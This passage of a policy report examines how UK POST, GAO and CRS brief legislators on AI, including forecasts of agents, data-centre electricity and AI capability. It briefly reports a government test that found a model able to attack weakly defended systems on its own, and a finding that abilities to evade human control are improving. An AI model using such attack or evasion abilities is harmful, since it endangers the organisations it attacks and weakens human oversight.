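| By week 10 | Two parliamentary researchers have checked the draft, and POST sends it to outside reviewers |
| Week 13 | The Head of POST and a professional editor make the final checks |

The literature review gives the fellow a basic understanding of the subject, its main themes and the names of people to interview, but it is not meant to be exhaustive. The interviews therefore matter a great deal, and 15 is not many. Bennett lists six kinds of interviewee: parliamentary researchers, academics, public interest organisations, companies, members of Parliament and civil servants. An even split would mean two or three interviews with companies. If the fellow needs to hear from more people, POST replaces some of the interviews with roundtables.

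Outside reviewers have ten working days to comment on the draft's accuracy, impartiality and focus. They include the POST Board, anyone the text mentions by name, the relevant government department or regulator, and contributors with different views. A department can correct factual errors about its own policy, but it may also press for more favourable wording. The main protection against this is that critics of the policy can comment on the same draft, and POST's authors and Head decide what stays in.

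Bennett counts it as an advantage that POST can work on any topic by relying on outside experts for technical knowledge. As a result, a fellow with no background in AI may have eight weeks to learn the subject and produce a first draft. Parliament does have some specialist help from Thematic Research Leads, academics who work there three days a week while keeping their university posts. One of them covers AI, and UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Thematic Research Leads* advertises a post in AI, digital and technology for April 2027 to March 2029.

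### What POST has published since 2023

The table below comes mainly from POST's lists, including *Digital technologies* and *Rapid response*. A rapid response is a shorter briefing that uses only parts of the POSTnote method. The table also includes a few papers on wider subjects that involve AI.

| Date | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2023 | POSTbrief | An introduction to AI |
| 9 January 2024 | POSTnote | Policy implications of AI |
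| 23 January 2024 | POSTnote | AI in teaching and assessment |
| 23 January 2024 | Resource | Glossary of AI terms |
| 26 April 2024 | POSTnote | Disinformation |
| 2 May 2024 | Rapid response | Effects of AI on society |
| 2 August 2024 | POSTbrief | Automated vehicles |
| 7 October 2024 | Four horizon-scanning articles | AI in regulation, education, the creative industries and work |
| 31 January 2025 | Two POSTnotes | AI in mental healthcare |
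| 23 December 2025 | POSTnote | AI and employment |
| 16 March 2026 | POSTnote | Data centres and their sustainability |
| 8 April 2026 | Rapid response | Facial recognition in policing |
| 8 June 2026 | Rapid response | AI for cyber resilience |
| 16 July 2026 | Rapid response | Estimating a person's age from an image |
| By 24 October 2026 | POSTnote | Children's use of screens and AI |

Most of these papers cover the effects of using AI in areas where Parliament already has responsibilities. The employment note describes how British workplaces use AI and how this affects job opportunities and working conditions. The data centre note covers the number of data centres in the UK and their effects on the environment. POST has two notes on AI in mental healthcare, one on the opportunities and the practicalities of delivery, and the other on ethics and regulation. The disinformation note covers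 how and why people spread false material, its real-world effects and attempts to counter it.

This approach suits select committees, which are POST's main audience and most of which are organised around government departments. It works less well when the answer depends on how capable AI becomes. An AI agent that could do a month of an accountant's work unaided would affect her job much more than a chatbot that helps her write letters, but a committee cannot learn from a survey of today's workplaces when to expect such an agent.

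POST also publishes on AI irregularly. It published no POSTnote with AI in its title between 31 January and 23 December 2025, then returned to the subject several times in 2026. It files its notes inconsistently, listing the two on mental healthcare only under health but one on consumer debt under digital technologies, so anyone looking for all its AI work has to check more than one list.

Members use these papers. In July 2025, three of them cited POST's research in a debate on generative AI in schools. Bennett counts 54 debates, committee reports and library briefings that cited POST research of any kind in the first seven months of that year. He notes that the count leaves out private meetings and uses without a citation. He also lists the government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* among the outside publications that cite POST. A citation shows that someone found a briefing useful enough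 to mention, but a member may cite one only to support a view she already held.

### The three briefings closest to frontier AI

Devyani Gajjar wrote POST's introduction to AI, *Artificial intelligence: An explainer*, published in December 2023. It covers how people use AI, how the technology works, why it is advancing, what it can do, and what concerns it raises. It also has a section on perceptions of AI and an appendix of definitions. POST reported that experts disagree about whether, how and when anyone will achieve more advanced forms of AI.

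That fairly describes expert opinion, but a committee also needs to know how much the experts disagree. If half of them expect human-level AI by 2030 and the other half by 2035, Parliament has reason to start work on it now. If the other half expect it never to happen, members may reasonably disagree about what to do first.

The explainer also supplied terms for POST's later glossary. In the glossary, POST warns that definitions of AI terms are not universally agreed and change quickly. This is a practical problem for legislators, because any law on AI has to say which systems it covers, and courts may still be applying that definition ten years later.

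In January 2024 POST followed the explainer with a POSTnote on AI policy, which covered the benefits and risks of AI and how the UK regulates it or might do so in future. POST found that AI affects security, privacy, transparency, liability, labour rights, intellectual property and disinformation, and that it presents both risks and benefits to democracy. The UK had no dedicated AI legislation. Existing laws on data protection, equality, human rights and intellectual property restricted the use of AI, and the government's "pro-innovation" approach of March 2023 largely left existing regulators to enforce them.

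The note's legal findings would have helped a committee in early 2024 decide whether the UK needed an AI law. A financial regulator can act against a bank that uses AI unfairly, for instance, but it is less clear who should act if a developer releases a general-purpose model that helps hackers. Readers now need to check each law and policy in the note for changes since January 2024.

The third paper, POST's June 2026 rapid response on AI for cyber resilience, has a section headed "Frontier AI". POST asked what cyber resilience is, how AI can improve it, and what stands in the way. Cyber resilience is an organisation's ability to keep delivering its services and protect its data despite attacks and other security failures. The subject was timely because the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was at report stage in the Commons in May 2026. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which leads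 the UK's defence against cyber threats, had classed 204 of 429 incidents in its 2025 review as nationally significant.

POST reports that AI may help defenders by spotting unusual network activity, flagging phishing emails, finding software flaws and summarising incidents for responders. It may also help attackers. On frontier AI, POST quotes a National Cyber Security Centre forecast about cyber intrusion, along with one test result. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute evaluated a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". The finding led two government departments to send business leaders an open letter about AI cyber threats.

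This is good evidence, because the Institute tested the model itself and had no product to sell. But it is narrow, since a model that can break into a small, badly defended company may still fail against a well-defended bank. In the same paper, POST reports that 28% of the public sector's IT estate in 2024 was "risky legacy" systems, which are old, hard to update and at high risk of attack. Together, these findings raise the question for ministers of how many public bodies are weak enough for such a model to attack. POST puts the findings under separate headings and does not connect them.

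POST lists frontier models as one of four challenges, along with old infrastructure, dependence on foreign technology and a lack of AI skills, but draws no conclusion of its own about how dangerous they are. It gives roughly twice as much space to "edge AI", which runs on a local device such as a phone instead of in a distant data centre. The choice of experts may be part of the reason. Of the nine people POST thanks for their time, two are from the National Edge AI Hub, seven work at universities, and none works for a frontier developer or the AI Security Institute.

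The paper also contains two small errors that do not affect its argument. POST dates the government's pro-innovation approach to February 2024, eleven months later than in its own POSTnote, and once calls the Institute by its former name, the AI Safety Institute.

### The 2024 horizon scan

POST also does horizon scanning. In early 2024 it asked parliamentary staff and experts at more than 60 British universities and colleges which policy issues were likely to matter over the next two to five years. *Horizon Scan 2024* reports that they named 2,903 topics, with evidence, using an online tool from the Open University.

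POST then grouped the topics under 12 broad "missions". An AI tool sorted each mission's topics into ten themes, which parliamentary staff checked against the underlying evidence. Staff wrote up many of the themes as short articles, which university researchers reviewed before publication. POST says using AI let it consult more people than it normally could.

On average, this process grouped about 242 topics under each mission and about 24 under each theme. Suppose four of the 242 contributions under one mission warned that people might lose control of advanced AI systems, and 60 were about regulating AI at work or in public services. A tool that had to produce ten themes would quite likely put the four inside a general theme on AI regulation. Staff might notice them when they read the evidence, but a rare concern, even a serious one, is easier to lose than a common one.

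POST calls the method "Delphi 2.0". Its three steps are identifying issues, clustering them and setting priorities. An ordinary Delphi study would also include a second round with the original contributors, but POST does not describe one. The scan is therefore better evidence of what experts raised than of what they would agree on after seeing one another's reasons.

Four articles from October 2024 have AI in their titles. In them, POST asks how the UK should regulate AI when other countries are taking different approaches, how schools should use AI and whether people should learn about it, and how new technology affects rightsholders and human creativity. The article on work discusses the lack of guidelines, blurred boundaries between work and private life, and the need to retrain workers. Other articles mention AI in passing, such as one on how digital technologies and AI could help with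 problems like climate change and inequality.

None of the four titles mentions frontier models or loss of control. POST's advisory committee for the scan included Jessica Bland, deputy director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but the committee's job was to guide and evaluate the project, and the contributors supplied the topics.

The published method does not include estimating probabilities, and its only time frame is a window of two to five years, from early 2026 to early 2029, that applies to every issue. A member therefore could not use the scan to decide whether AI or prison reform would need attention sooner. AI regulation has been an issue for Parliament within that window, but almost anyone following the news in 2024 would have expected that.

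In June 2026, POST still presented the 2024 scan as its current one. Bennett concedes that even with horizon scanning, POST cannot anticipate every subject Parliament will need evidence on.

### A first paper on the future of AI

POST's lists contain no published title devoted to frontier models, loss of control or AI timelines. This holds for the digital technologies list (January 2024 to 24 October 2026), POSTnotes (October 2023 to May 2024 and January 2025 to April 2026), rapid responses (July 2025 to early May 2026) and POST's research of every kind (11 May to 16 July 2026). Only the digital technologies list covers the second half of 2024, and it omits some AI papers. A paper can also contain relevant passages that its title doesn't indicate, as the cyber resilience paper does.

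POST's coverage of AI may soon change. On 28 July 2026, POST announced a POSTnote called "Future of artificial intelligence (AI)". Its main questions, according to POST's *Future research* page, are which models developers are making, what those models will be able to do and how safe they will be. On 26 November, the page still listed the project as approved work.

POST's call for contributions, which appears in Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *New inquiry launched into support for jurors in England and Wales* (2026), is much closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than anything in the earlier titles. It names world models, which simulate parts of the real world, as well as self-improving AI, AI agents and the possibility of artificial general intelligence. It mentions benefits such as scientific discovery and risks including misuse, the loss of human oversight, models that nobody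 can control, and the difficulty of aligning AI with human values. POST also asks what safeguards people are proposing.

The call closed on 18 September, and POST expected to publish in December. If the 13 weeks of work began when the call closed, they would end on 18 December, and outside reviewers would have received the draft in late November. Their job may have been difficult, because a 3,600-word briefing has about 2,100 words for its key issues, and this one would have to cover several research fields, their uses, the risks and the safeguards in that space.

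In its call, POST asks what future AI systems may be able to do, but not when. It could still report estimates from the literature, and a range of dates with reasons would be useful even if experts disagreed. A committee planning its work for 2027 would treat self-improving AI quite differently if experts expected it within two years rather than twenty.

POST plans a second AI paper for the same month, on models that design new drugs. The paper will cover how developers and regulators can validate a model's predictions, and how UK rules apply to AI-selected drug candidates. Research and Innovation Portsmouth gives the same deadline for contributions to both papers.

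### The libraries and the all-party group

Others in Parliament may have written about subjects missing from POST's list. The House of Commons Library, which belongs to the same research team as POST, helps members with bills, debates and constituents' problems. The House of Lords has its own library, which also prepares briefings for debates. When a question goes beyond its recent briefings, POST normally refers it to the libraries.

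The House of Lords Library (2023) covered advanced AI before POST did, in a briefing for a debate on 24 July that year about the technology's development, risks and possible regulation. POST's explainer came out almost five months later.

The House of Lords Library has since covered loss of control directly. It cites the AI Security Institute's December 2025 finding that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control are improving. Nobody knows how quickly these abilities will advance or whether AI systems would use them. The library reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. Some argue that it could threaten human existence if an AI system controlled weapons or financial systems. POST tries not to duplicate the libraries' work, so this coverage may be one reason POST took longer to approve a paper on the subject.

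The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) is easy to confuse with POST, but it is an informal, cross-party group run by and for members of both Houses, not a parliamentary office (APPG AI 2025). It dates from January 2017. Its current brochure calls it Parliament's "only permanent, authoritative voice" on AI (APPG AI 2026), although the group is informal and Parliament also has two libraries and a science office. The group aims to unleash AI's full potential in every sector while ensuring responsible use, whereas POST tries not to promote or oppose any technology.

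The APPG held its own horizon-scanning session in January 2026. The session looked decades ahead and covered AI agents, models aimed at artificial general intelligence, and designs that might replace large language models, according to APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026). The speakers included the chief AI officer of the software company IFS and a partner at the law firm Osborne Clarke. Members could hear more about frontier AI there than they could learn from the titles in POST's scan, but they were hearing from a few invited speakers, some with a commercial interest in the subject. Reporting the session as Parliament's official horizon scan would give those speakers' opinions an authority they don't have.

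## Where outside forecasts enter the work

GAO, CRS and POST seldom make their own forecasts about AI, but they quote other people's. To judge how far she can rely on one of these forecasts, a legislator needs to know who produced it and how, and whether anyone disagrees.

Four publications show how much the offices' practice varies: GAO's September 2025 Spotlight on AI agents, its 2026 competitiveness framework, and two CRS reports on data centres, from May and September 2026. All four contain outside figures or lead to them, so they are good evidence of how the offices handle such figures but not of how often they use them.

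### The 15 percent forecast

*AI Agents* (2025), GAO's two-page Spotlight, tells Congress that "one organization" anticipates agents may make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions by 2028. It doesn't name the organisation, and the only outside reference it lists is the Georgetown report on agents.

The organisation is almost certainly Gartner, a company that sells technology research and advice to businesses. In October 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that AI agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. The percentage, the year and the phrase "day-to-day work decisions" all match the forecast in the Spotlight. Gartner (2025) repeated the prediction in June 2025, three months before the Spotlight. GAO also had access to Gartner's research, as a GAO librarian searched Gartner's database for the competitiveness framework.

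Gartner wrote that agents "will" make these decisions, and GAO changed this to "may". GAO's wording is more cautious but harder to test. If agents make 3% of work decisions in 2028, Gartner will have been wrong, but GAO could still defend its version.

Gartner didn't explain in either announcement how it arrived at 15% or what counts as a decision. The starting figure of 0% is odd, since banks' software was blocking suspicious card payments without human approval long before 2024. Gartner presumably leaves out older kinds of automation, but then somebody has to decide which systems count as agents. It will be very difficult to check in 2028 whether the forecast came true.

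The October announcement contains other forecasts that would help a reader judge this one. For example, Gartner predicted that by 2030, 30% of knowledge workers would be enhanced by, and dependent on, technologies such as brain-machine interfaces, up from less than 1% in 2024. A member of Congress who doubted that prediction might reasonably have given the 15% figure less weight.

In June 2025, Gartner was also much more sceptical about agents than GAO's sentence suggests. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did so. It also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. This forecast and the one in GAO's sentence could both be right, because many projects can fail while the successful ones spread widely. But a committee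 deciding how urgently to regulate agents would want to know about both.

The only survey in that announcement is a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents and 42% said it had invested conservatively. People who choose to attend a technology company's webinar are probably more interested in agents than most, and the poll didn't include a question about how many decisions agents were making.

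Gartner also published two different forecasts for AI agents within about nine weeks. In June it expected 33% of business software applications to include agentic AI by 2028. In August, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% would have agents for specific tasks by 2026. If Gartner used the same definition of an agent both times, it raised its forecast and brought it forward by two years. If not, readers need both definitions to compare the figures.

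GAO did include one figure that might temper expectations, from a study it didn't name: the best agent tested could complete only about 30% of software development tasks by itself. This figure describes what agents could do at the time in one field, so it isn't a competing forecast. GAO gave no second estimate for 2028 and didn't discuss how accurate Gartner's earlier predictions had been. A two-page briefing has little room for that, but it had room to name Gartner, which GAO called only "one organization".

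### How much electricity data centres will use

Outside forecasts are central to the offices' work on electricity. GAO's April 2025 assessment of generative AI quotes one, and CRS relies on them in both of its 2026 reports.

The May version of *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), puts data centres' use in 2023 at about 176 terawatt-hours, or 4.4% of US electricity. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, about what 95,000 average American households use in a year. CRS writes that "some projections" show use doubling or tripling by 2028, which would be 352 to 528 terawatt-hours.

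The footnote cites only one study for this, the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* by Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A reader who didn't check might think several groups had independently reached the same conclusion. CRS gives no alternative figure for 2028.

CRS did much better four months later in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), which gives two ranges for how much power data centres will need in 2030. One comes from the Berkeley laboratory's new study, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which the Department of Energy produced because Congress had asked for it in the Energy Act of 2020. The other comes from *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body that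 works closely with electricity companies.

The growth rates and implied totals in this table are calculated from the two groups' figures.

| | Berkeley laboratory | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Use in 2024 | 192 terawatt-hours | 177–192 terawatt-hours |
| Use in 2030 | 521–843 terawatt-hours | 380–790 terawatt-hours |
| Growth per year | About 18–28% | About 12–28% |
| Share of US electricity in 2030 | 9.5–15.3% | 9–17% |
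| Total US electricity use this implies | About 5,500 terawatt-hours | About 4,200–4,600 terawatt-hours |

The figures for 2030 range from 380 to 843 terawatt-hours. The gap of 463 terawatt-hours is more than twice what all US data centres used in 2024, and roughly what 44 million households use in a year. Congress might need to approve far more power lines if the highest figure is right than if the lowest is.

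A member who quoted only the two groups' nearly identical percentages would miss most of their disagreement. At the low end, Berkeley's figure is 141 terawatt-hours higher than EPRI's, yet both come to about 9% of US electricity, apparently because the groups expect very different totals for the whole country.

Part of the difference probably comes from the methods. The National Academies describe the Berkeley laboratory's approach as bottom-up, which means adding up the electricity that each kind of equipment uses. EPRI built low, medium and high scenarios from state-by-state data on data centres that were operating, under construction or announced. EPRI says its range is wide because nobody knows how many planned projects companies will build or how quickly new sites will reach full use.

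The definitions also differ, but this explains less of the disagreement. CRS notes that the Berkeley study leaves out cryptocurrency, while the EPRI data that CRS used for its maps include it. That should make EPRI's figures higher, yet its low estimate for 2030 is well below Berkeley's. The two groups agree closely about 2024, so most of the disagreement must be about growth.

Future growth depends partly on how efficient computer chips become, and estimates of past gains differ widely. In its May report, the Congressional Research Service cites the chipmaker Nvidia's figure that its chips had become 4,000 times more efficient in ten years, or about 130% a year. The International Energy Agency estimated an improvement of at least 100 times between 2008 and 2023, or at least about 36% a year. Nvidia was describing its own products and may have measured efficiency differently. Extending one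 trend instead of the other would give a very different forecast for 2030.

The Berkeley laboratory's estimates also hardly changed, although a reader could easily think they had risen sharply because CRS used different years and units in its two reports. If use grows at a steady rate from 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 to the laboratory's new range for 2030, it will reach about 374 to 515 in 2028. The earlier study's range for that year, two to three times the 2023 figure, was 352 to 528. EPRI's new range for 2030, however, is about 60% higher than the one it published in 2024, mainly because companies had announced or begun so many new projects.

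### Which way the forecasts tend to be wrong

Lawson and colleagues also report evidence that forecasts of data-centre demand are too high. A study for an environmental advocacy group found that forecasts tend to overestimate how many data centres companies will build. An investment bank estimated that only about 50–60% of the capacity due in the next one to two years would open on time. In May 2026, grid operators in many parts of the country lowered their forecasts for that summer, partly because large sites were connecting more slowly than expected.

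This is useful because the two main ranges rest on assumptions that a member of Congress cannot easily check. CRS also makes clear that an advocacy group paid for one of the studies. It is less clear about the investment bank, which the footnote shows was Goldman Sachs. The bank's article was headed "US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027", so it evidently expected very rapid growth as well as delays. Both are possible because a late data centre may still open in time to count towards demand in 2030.

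CRS doesn't balance these criticisms with forecasts that proved too low, although there is at least one good example. In June 2025, 451 Research, part of the data company S&P Global, forecast that US data centres would need 58 gigawatts of grid power by the end of the year. The actual figure was about 64.4 gigawatts, according to S&P Global (2026), so the forecast was about a tenth too low even though it looked only six months ahead. One miss doesn't show that the 2030 ranges are too low, but it gives members a reason not to assume that forecasts are always too high.

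The S&P figure measures power at a given moment, in gigawatts, while the Berkeley laboratory's measures energy used over a year, in terawatt-hours. If 64.4 gigawatts ran all year, the total would be 564 terawatt-hours, nearly three times the laboratory's figure for 2024. The S&P figure includes cryptocurrency mining and is probably closer to the most that sites can draw than to their average use.

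CRS's answer on future demand omits another official estimate. The US Energy Information Administration projects that data-centre servers will use 446 to 818 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, according to *Data Center Power Demand Could Triple Share of Commercial Electricity Use*, a trade-press article from Construction Owners. This range looks much like the Berkeley laboratory's, but it is for a date twenty years later.

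The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the Energy Information Administration's figure covers only servers, while the laboratory's also includes cooling and everything else in a data centre. CRS puts computing and other electronic equipment at roughly half of a data centre's use. On that basis, the administration's 2050 projection would be about 900 to 1,600 terawatt-hours for whole data centres, which would still mean much slower growth after 2030 than before. CRS's analysts knew of the administration's outlook, because they cite it on natural gas elsewhere in the same report.

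These figures cover everything data centres do, including storing files, streaming films and processing payments, so none is a forecast of AI's own electricity use. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 EPRI estimate that AI accounted for 10–20% of data centres' energy use, which would be about 18 to 35 terawatt-hours of the 2023 total. That estimate covers all AI, and GAO found in 2025 that nobody could supply the share for generative AI alone.

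### Electricity prices and jobs

CRS handles the effect on electricity prices much as it handles demand. Lawson and colleagues cite researchers led by North Carolina State University, who calculated that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise average US electricity costs by 6% to 29%, and by up to 57% in some regions. A team led by Carnegie Mellon University calculated an 8% rise in average generation costs by 2030.

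These results are less alike than they seem because generation is only part of a customer's bill, which also covers power lines and other services. If generation makes up half of a household's bill, an 8% rise in generation costs would add about 4% to the bill. CRS notes that one figure is for generation but doesn't explain how this affects the comparison.

CRS also reports past evidence that casts doubt on the two projections. Between 2019 and 2025, electricity prices generally fell in the states where data-centre demand grew most, possibly because electricity companies spread their fixed costs over more sales. CRS warns that this may not continue where there is little spare generating capacity. Members therefore get a more complicated answer than a single number, but a fair account of what researchers know.

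GAO is much vaguer about jobs. In its Spotlight on agents, GAO reports that research on employment is limited, and that AI can make some workers more productive while displacing others. It doesn't name the researchers or estimate how many people might lose their jobs. In the opening pages of the competitiveness framework, GAO mentions economic growth and job dislocation as possible effects of AI but gives no figure for either.

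GAO was probably sensible to leave a number out of a two-page briefing if it thought the evidence was poor. But the briefing includes the 15% forecast, and a reader may try to work out the effect on jobs from that. Suppose an insurance office makes 1,000 decisions a day, and agents take over the 150 easiest. If each of these takes a minute and each of the others takes ten, the agents have taken over 15% of the decisions but less than 2% of the work. If they take over the 150 hardest instead, the effect will be much larger. Congress can learn very little from the forecast alone about how many people the office will still need.

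### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

The offices use outside forecasts of AI's abilities much less than outside forecasts of electricity demand. CRS cited Epoch AI in its 2025 report on regulation, but only for the computing power used to train existing models. POST's June 2026 paper quoted a forecast about cyber intrusion and attributed it to the National Cyber Security Centre. POST's 2023 introduction to AI reported that experts disagreed about when more advanced AI would arrive.

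The Spotlight on agents would have been a natural place for more outside forecasts. It cites neither METR, which studies how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, nor Epoch AI. It also doesn't cite any forecasting platform or survey of AI researchers, or mention the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts. Its only figure for the future comes from a business consultancy. GAO did survey experts for the competitiveness framework, but asked them what makes nations competitive, not when AI would reach a particular level of ability.

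The UK government has published a report on scenarios for AI in 2030. Bennett lists it among publications that cite POST, but POST is not known to have used the report. POST has better reason to use such work in its forthcoming paper on the future of AI.

In its data-centre reports, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) comes closest to forecasting AI progress when it discusses the power needed to train models. In May, it told Congress that training one large model had required 25.3 megawatts, and that the power needed to train such models could double every year. After five years of doubling, it would be about 810 megawatts, close to the full capacity of the largest new data centres CRS describes. CRS doesn't mention how long the trend might last. More power also doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model, since developers may find better methods.

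The source is the *AI Index Report 2025*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). CRS names it only in a footnote and calls it "a report released in April 2025" in the text.

The table compares how GAO and CRS presented the main statements about the future in three of these publications.

| Statement | Where it appears | Who made it | Does the office name the source? | Does it discuss the method or possible error? | Does it give a rival figure? |
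|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents may make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028 | GAO, September 2025 | Almost certainly Gartner | No | No | No |
| AI may displace some workers | GAO, September 2025 | Unnamed researchers | No | Only that research is limited | No figure at all |
| Data centres' energy use could double or triple by 2028 | Congressional Research Service, May 2026 | Shehabi and colleagues | In a footnote | One assumption, in a footnote | No |
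| Power for training large models could double every year | Congressional Research Service, May 2026 | Stanford HAI | In a footnote | Only a reason for the trend | No |
| Data centres will use 521–843 terawatt-hours in 2030 | Lawson and colleagues, September 2026 | Smith and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with critics | Yes, from EPRI |
| Electricity costs could rise by 6–29% | Lawson and colleagues, September 2026 | Team led by North Carolina State University | Yes | Partly | Yes, from a team led by Carnegie Mellon |

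Length may explain some of the contrast. The September report runs to 17 pages and GAO's publication to two. But CRS's May report is also 17 pages long, so length can't be the only reason. Another is that the September report has a question specifically about future demand, whereas the earlier projections appear in passing, in an introduction and in an explanation of why data centres use so much energy. Analysts may well check a figure more carefully when it answers a question.

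### Data that arrive through an index

Indirect use means that an office cites an index or report that relies on an outside group's data, without citing the group itself. The reader then sees a university or newspaper named as the source, and has to check that organisation's sources to find out who collected the data.

GAO's competitiveness framework, for example, suggests the number of "notable machine learning models" as an indicator and attributes it to Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which ranks 36 countries. In *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) refer readers to Epoch AI for this indicator and thank Epoch AI for providing data. GAO also lists another of the tool's indicators that depends on counting notable models, the balance between universities and companies in producing them.

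The case is weaker for the Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news company. The indicators GAO took from it include "significant machine learning systems" and the "estimated total training compute of notable AI models". Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models and publishes estimates of the computing power used to train them. Its data are free to use with credit, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*. Tortoise may therefore have used the database, but similar wording doesn't prove it.

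CRS's figure of 25.3 megawatts may have reached Congress by a similar route, from Epoch AI through Stanford's AI Index and then CRS. The index relies on Epoch AI for its data on notable models, at least in the edition after the one CRS used, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Indirect use matters because the figures depend on what someone chose to count. Epoch AI's staff select models for their database by hand, using criteria such as technical advances, historical importance and how often researchers cite them. Stanford HAI warns that the result isn't a census of all AI models. In its previous year's count, Stanford HAI listed 40 notable models from US institutions in 2024 and 15 from China. If the curators had missed five Chinese models, the US lead would be 2 to 1 rather than 2.7 to 1. A member who saw only the ranking wouldn't know it depended on these choices.

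GAO advises readers to consult the original indices, which often describe their data sources. A careful analyst could therefore find Epoch AI within a few minutes, but only if she knew it was worth looking, and most people who read a ranking probably won't look.

The electricity data went through even more steps before reaching Congress. Shehabi and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory used data from market research companies, including Omdia, the Dell'Oro Group and S&P Global, to produce a national estimate, which CRS then reported to Congress. Each step can add expertise, and the laboratory also had outside specialists review its drafts. However, several reports that cite the same study may look like independent confirmation when they all depend on data from the same few companies.

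Through GAO's framework, Congress gets Epoch AI's count of existing models and, at most, its estimates of how much computing power developers used to train them. These data don't predict what AI will do, so an office could use them in every report and still give members no information about future capabilities.

### Should the offices print forecasts of AI capability?

Neutrality is probably the best reason for leaving such forecasts out. Someone who expects AI to match human experts within three years will disagree about almost every AI bill with someone who expects it to take thirty. If POST or CRS printed only one of those dates, it would help one side. Many forecasters also have something to gain. For example, a developer that is raising money benefits if investors expect rapid progress.

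The offices' standards of evidence are another obstacle. GAO's source check can confirm only that someone made a forecast. An analyst could have confirmed that the 15% figure matched Gartner's announcement, but Congress would still not have known whether to believe it.

AI abilities are also harder to measure than electricity. The Berkeley laboratory and EPRI disagree about 2030, but they use the same unit and nearly agree about 2024. Researchers have no shared unit for AI abilities, and GAO found no widely accepted criteria even for AI's cyber abilities. A forecast of "human-level AI by 2030" might be right or wrong depending on how "human-level" is defined.

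A forecast can also become outdated while the briefing that contains it stays online. EPRI raised its estimates by about 60% in two years. CRS can revise a report after such a change, but POST doesn't normally update its briefings, so an old forecast could mislead members for years.

But legislation is slow. If a committee starts work on a testing law in 2027, the law might take effect in 2029 and remain in force for a decade, so the committee has to assume something about the models the law will apply to. Electricity planners face the same problem. Lawson and colleagues note that building grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer than building a data centre. Planners therefore have to start before they know the demand.

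A report that says nothing about the future can lead readers to assume that nothing will change. A member who reads that the best agent completes about 30% of software tasks, but nothing about how fast that share is rising, may well plan for agents that complete about 30%. This implicit forecast is harder to challenge than a published estimate because nobody has written it down or given reasons for it.

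Neutrality is a strong objection to printing a single forecast but a much weaker one to printing several. Data centres are politically contentious too, with local opposition growing and the administration treating a shortage of power as a threat to American competitiveness. Yet CRS gave two forecast ranges, explained why they were uncertain and reported what critics said, without having to decide who was right.

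Measurement is the more serious problem, but an office can reduce it by choosing narrower forecasts. It is much easier to check whether an AI system has passed a particular test by a given date, or completed a programming job that takes an expert a week, than to settle whether it has reached human level. Narrower forecasts would cover only part of what members want to know, but people could score them later and learn which forecasters to trust.

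The case for including capability forecasts is stronger than the case against, provided the offices treat them as CRS treated electricity in September. The main remaining doubt is whether the range of forecasts would be narrow enough to help. If respected experts' estimates ran from two to fifty years, a committee couldn't use them to choose a date for a new law. It would still learn that it couldn't safely rule out the early dates, which might be reason enough to prepare an emergency power or require regular reports from developers.

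Congress could also make the job easier by requiring official studies. When CRS wrote about electricity, it could cite an official study because Congress had required one by law. Congress has also required a report from the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee. If that report becomes public, CRS and GAO will have an official estimate of AI progress to compare with outside ones.

Even a two-page Spotlight has room to describe an outside forecast better. GAO could have written that Gartner, a technology consultancy, predicts that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028 but doesn't explain its method in its public announcements. GAO could also have added that Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

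## How quickly the offices can follow AI

Even a carefully described forecast or test result goes out of date. Before an office publishes a result, researchers have to test a model and write up what they find, an analyst has to notice the result, and colleagues have to check the analyst's draft. Members then go on reading the published text as it becomes more out of date.

### From evidence to publication

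The table compares six publications from the three offices. The last column shows how long after its latest evidence each publication became available to the public. The offices rarely state when they stopped collecting evidence, so some of the evidence dates come from events a publication mentions, and the office may have used later evidence.

| Publication | Work began | Latest evidence | Public from | Delay |
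|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, AI competitiveness framework | June 2024 | Literature search up to the end of 2024; one event from October 2025 | 21 May 2026 | About 17 months for the literature, 7 for the event |
| GAO, Spotlight on AI agents | Not stated | Test result from March 2025 or later | September 2025 | 6 months at most |
| GAO, AI and cybersecurity | May 2026 at the latest | Incident in June 2026 | 20 November 2026 | About 5 months |
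| GAO, tests of four chatbots | Not stated | GAO's own tests in spring 2026 | 18 November 2026 | About 5 to 8 months |
| CRS, In Focus on AI and biosecurity | Not stated; first version July 2026 | Policy of 5 November 2026 | By 16 November 2026 | 11 days at most |
| POST, rapid response on cyber resilience | Not stated | Model test in April 2026; progress of a bill in May | 8 June 2026 | 1 to 2 months |

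The competitiveness framework has the oldest evidence. GAO limited its literature search to articles from 2014 to 2024, although it also mentions an October 2025 agreement between the United States and Japan on AI standards. The age of the literature probably matters little, because the framework lists factors such as research money and skilled workers, which were about as important in 2026 as in 2024.

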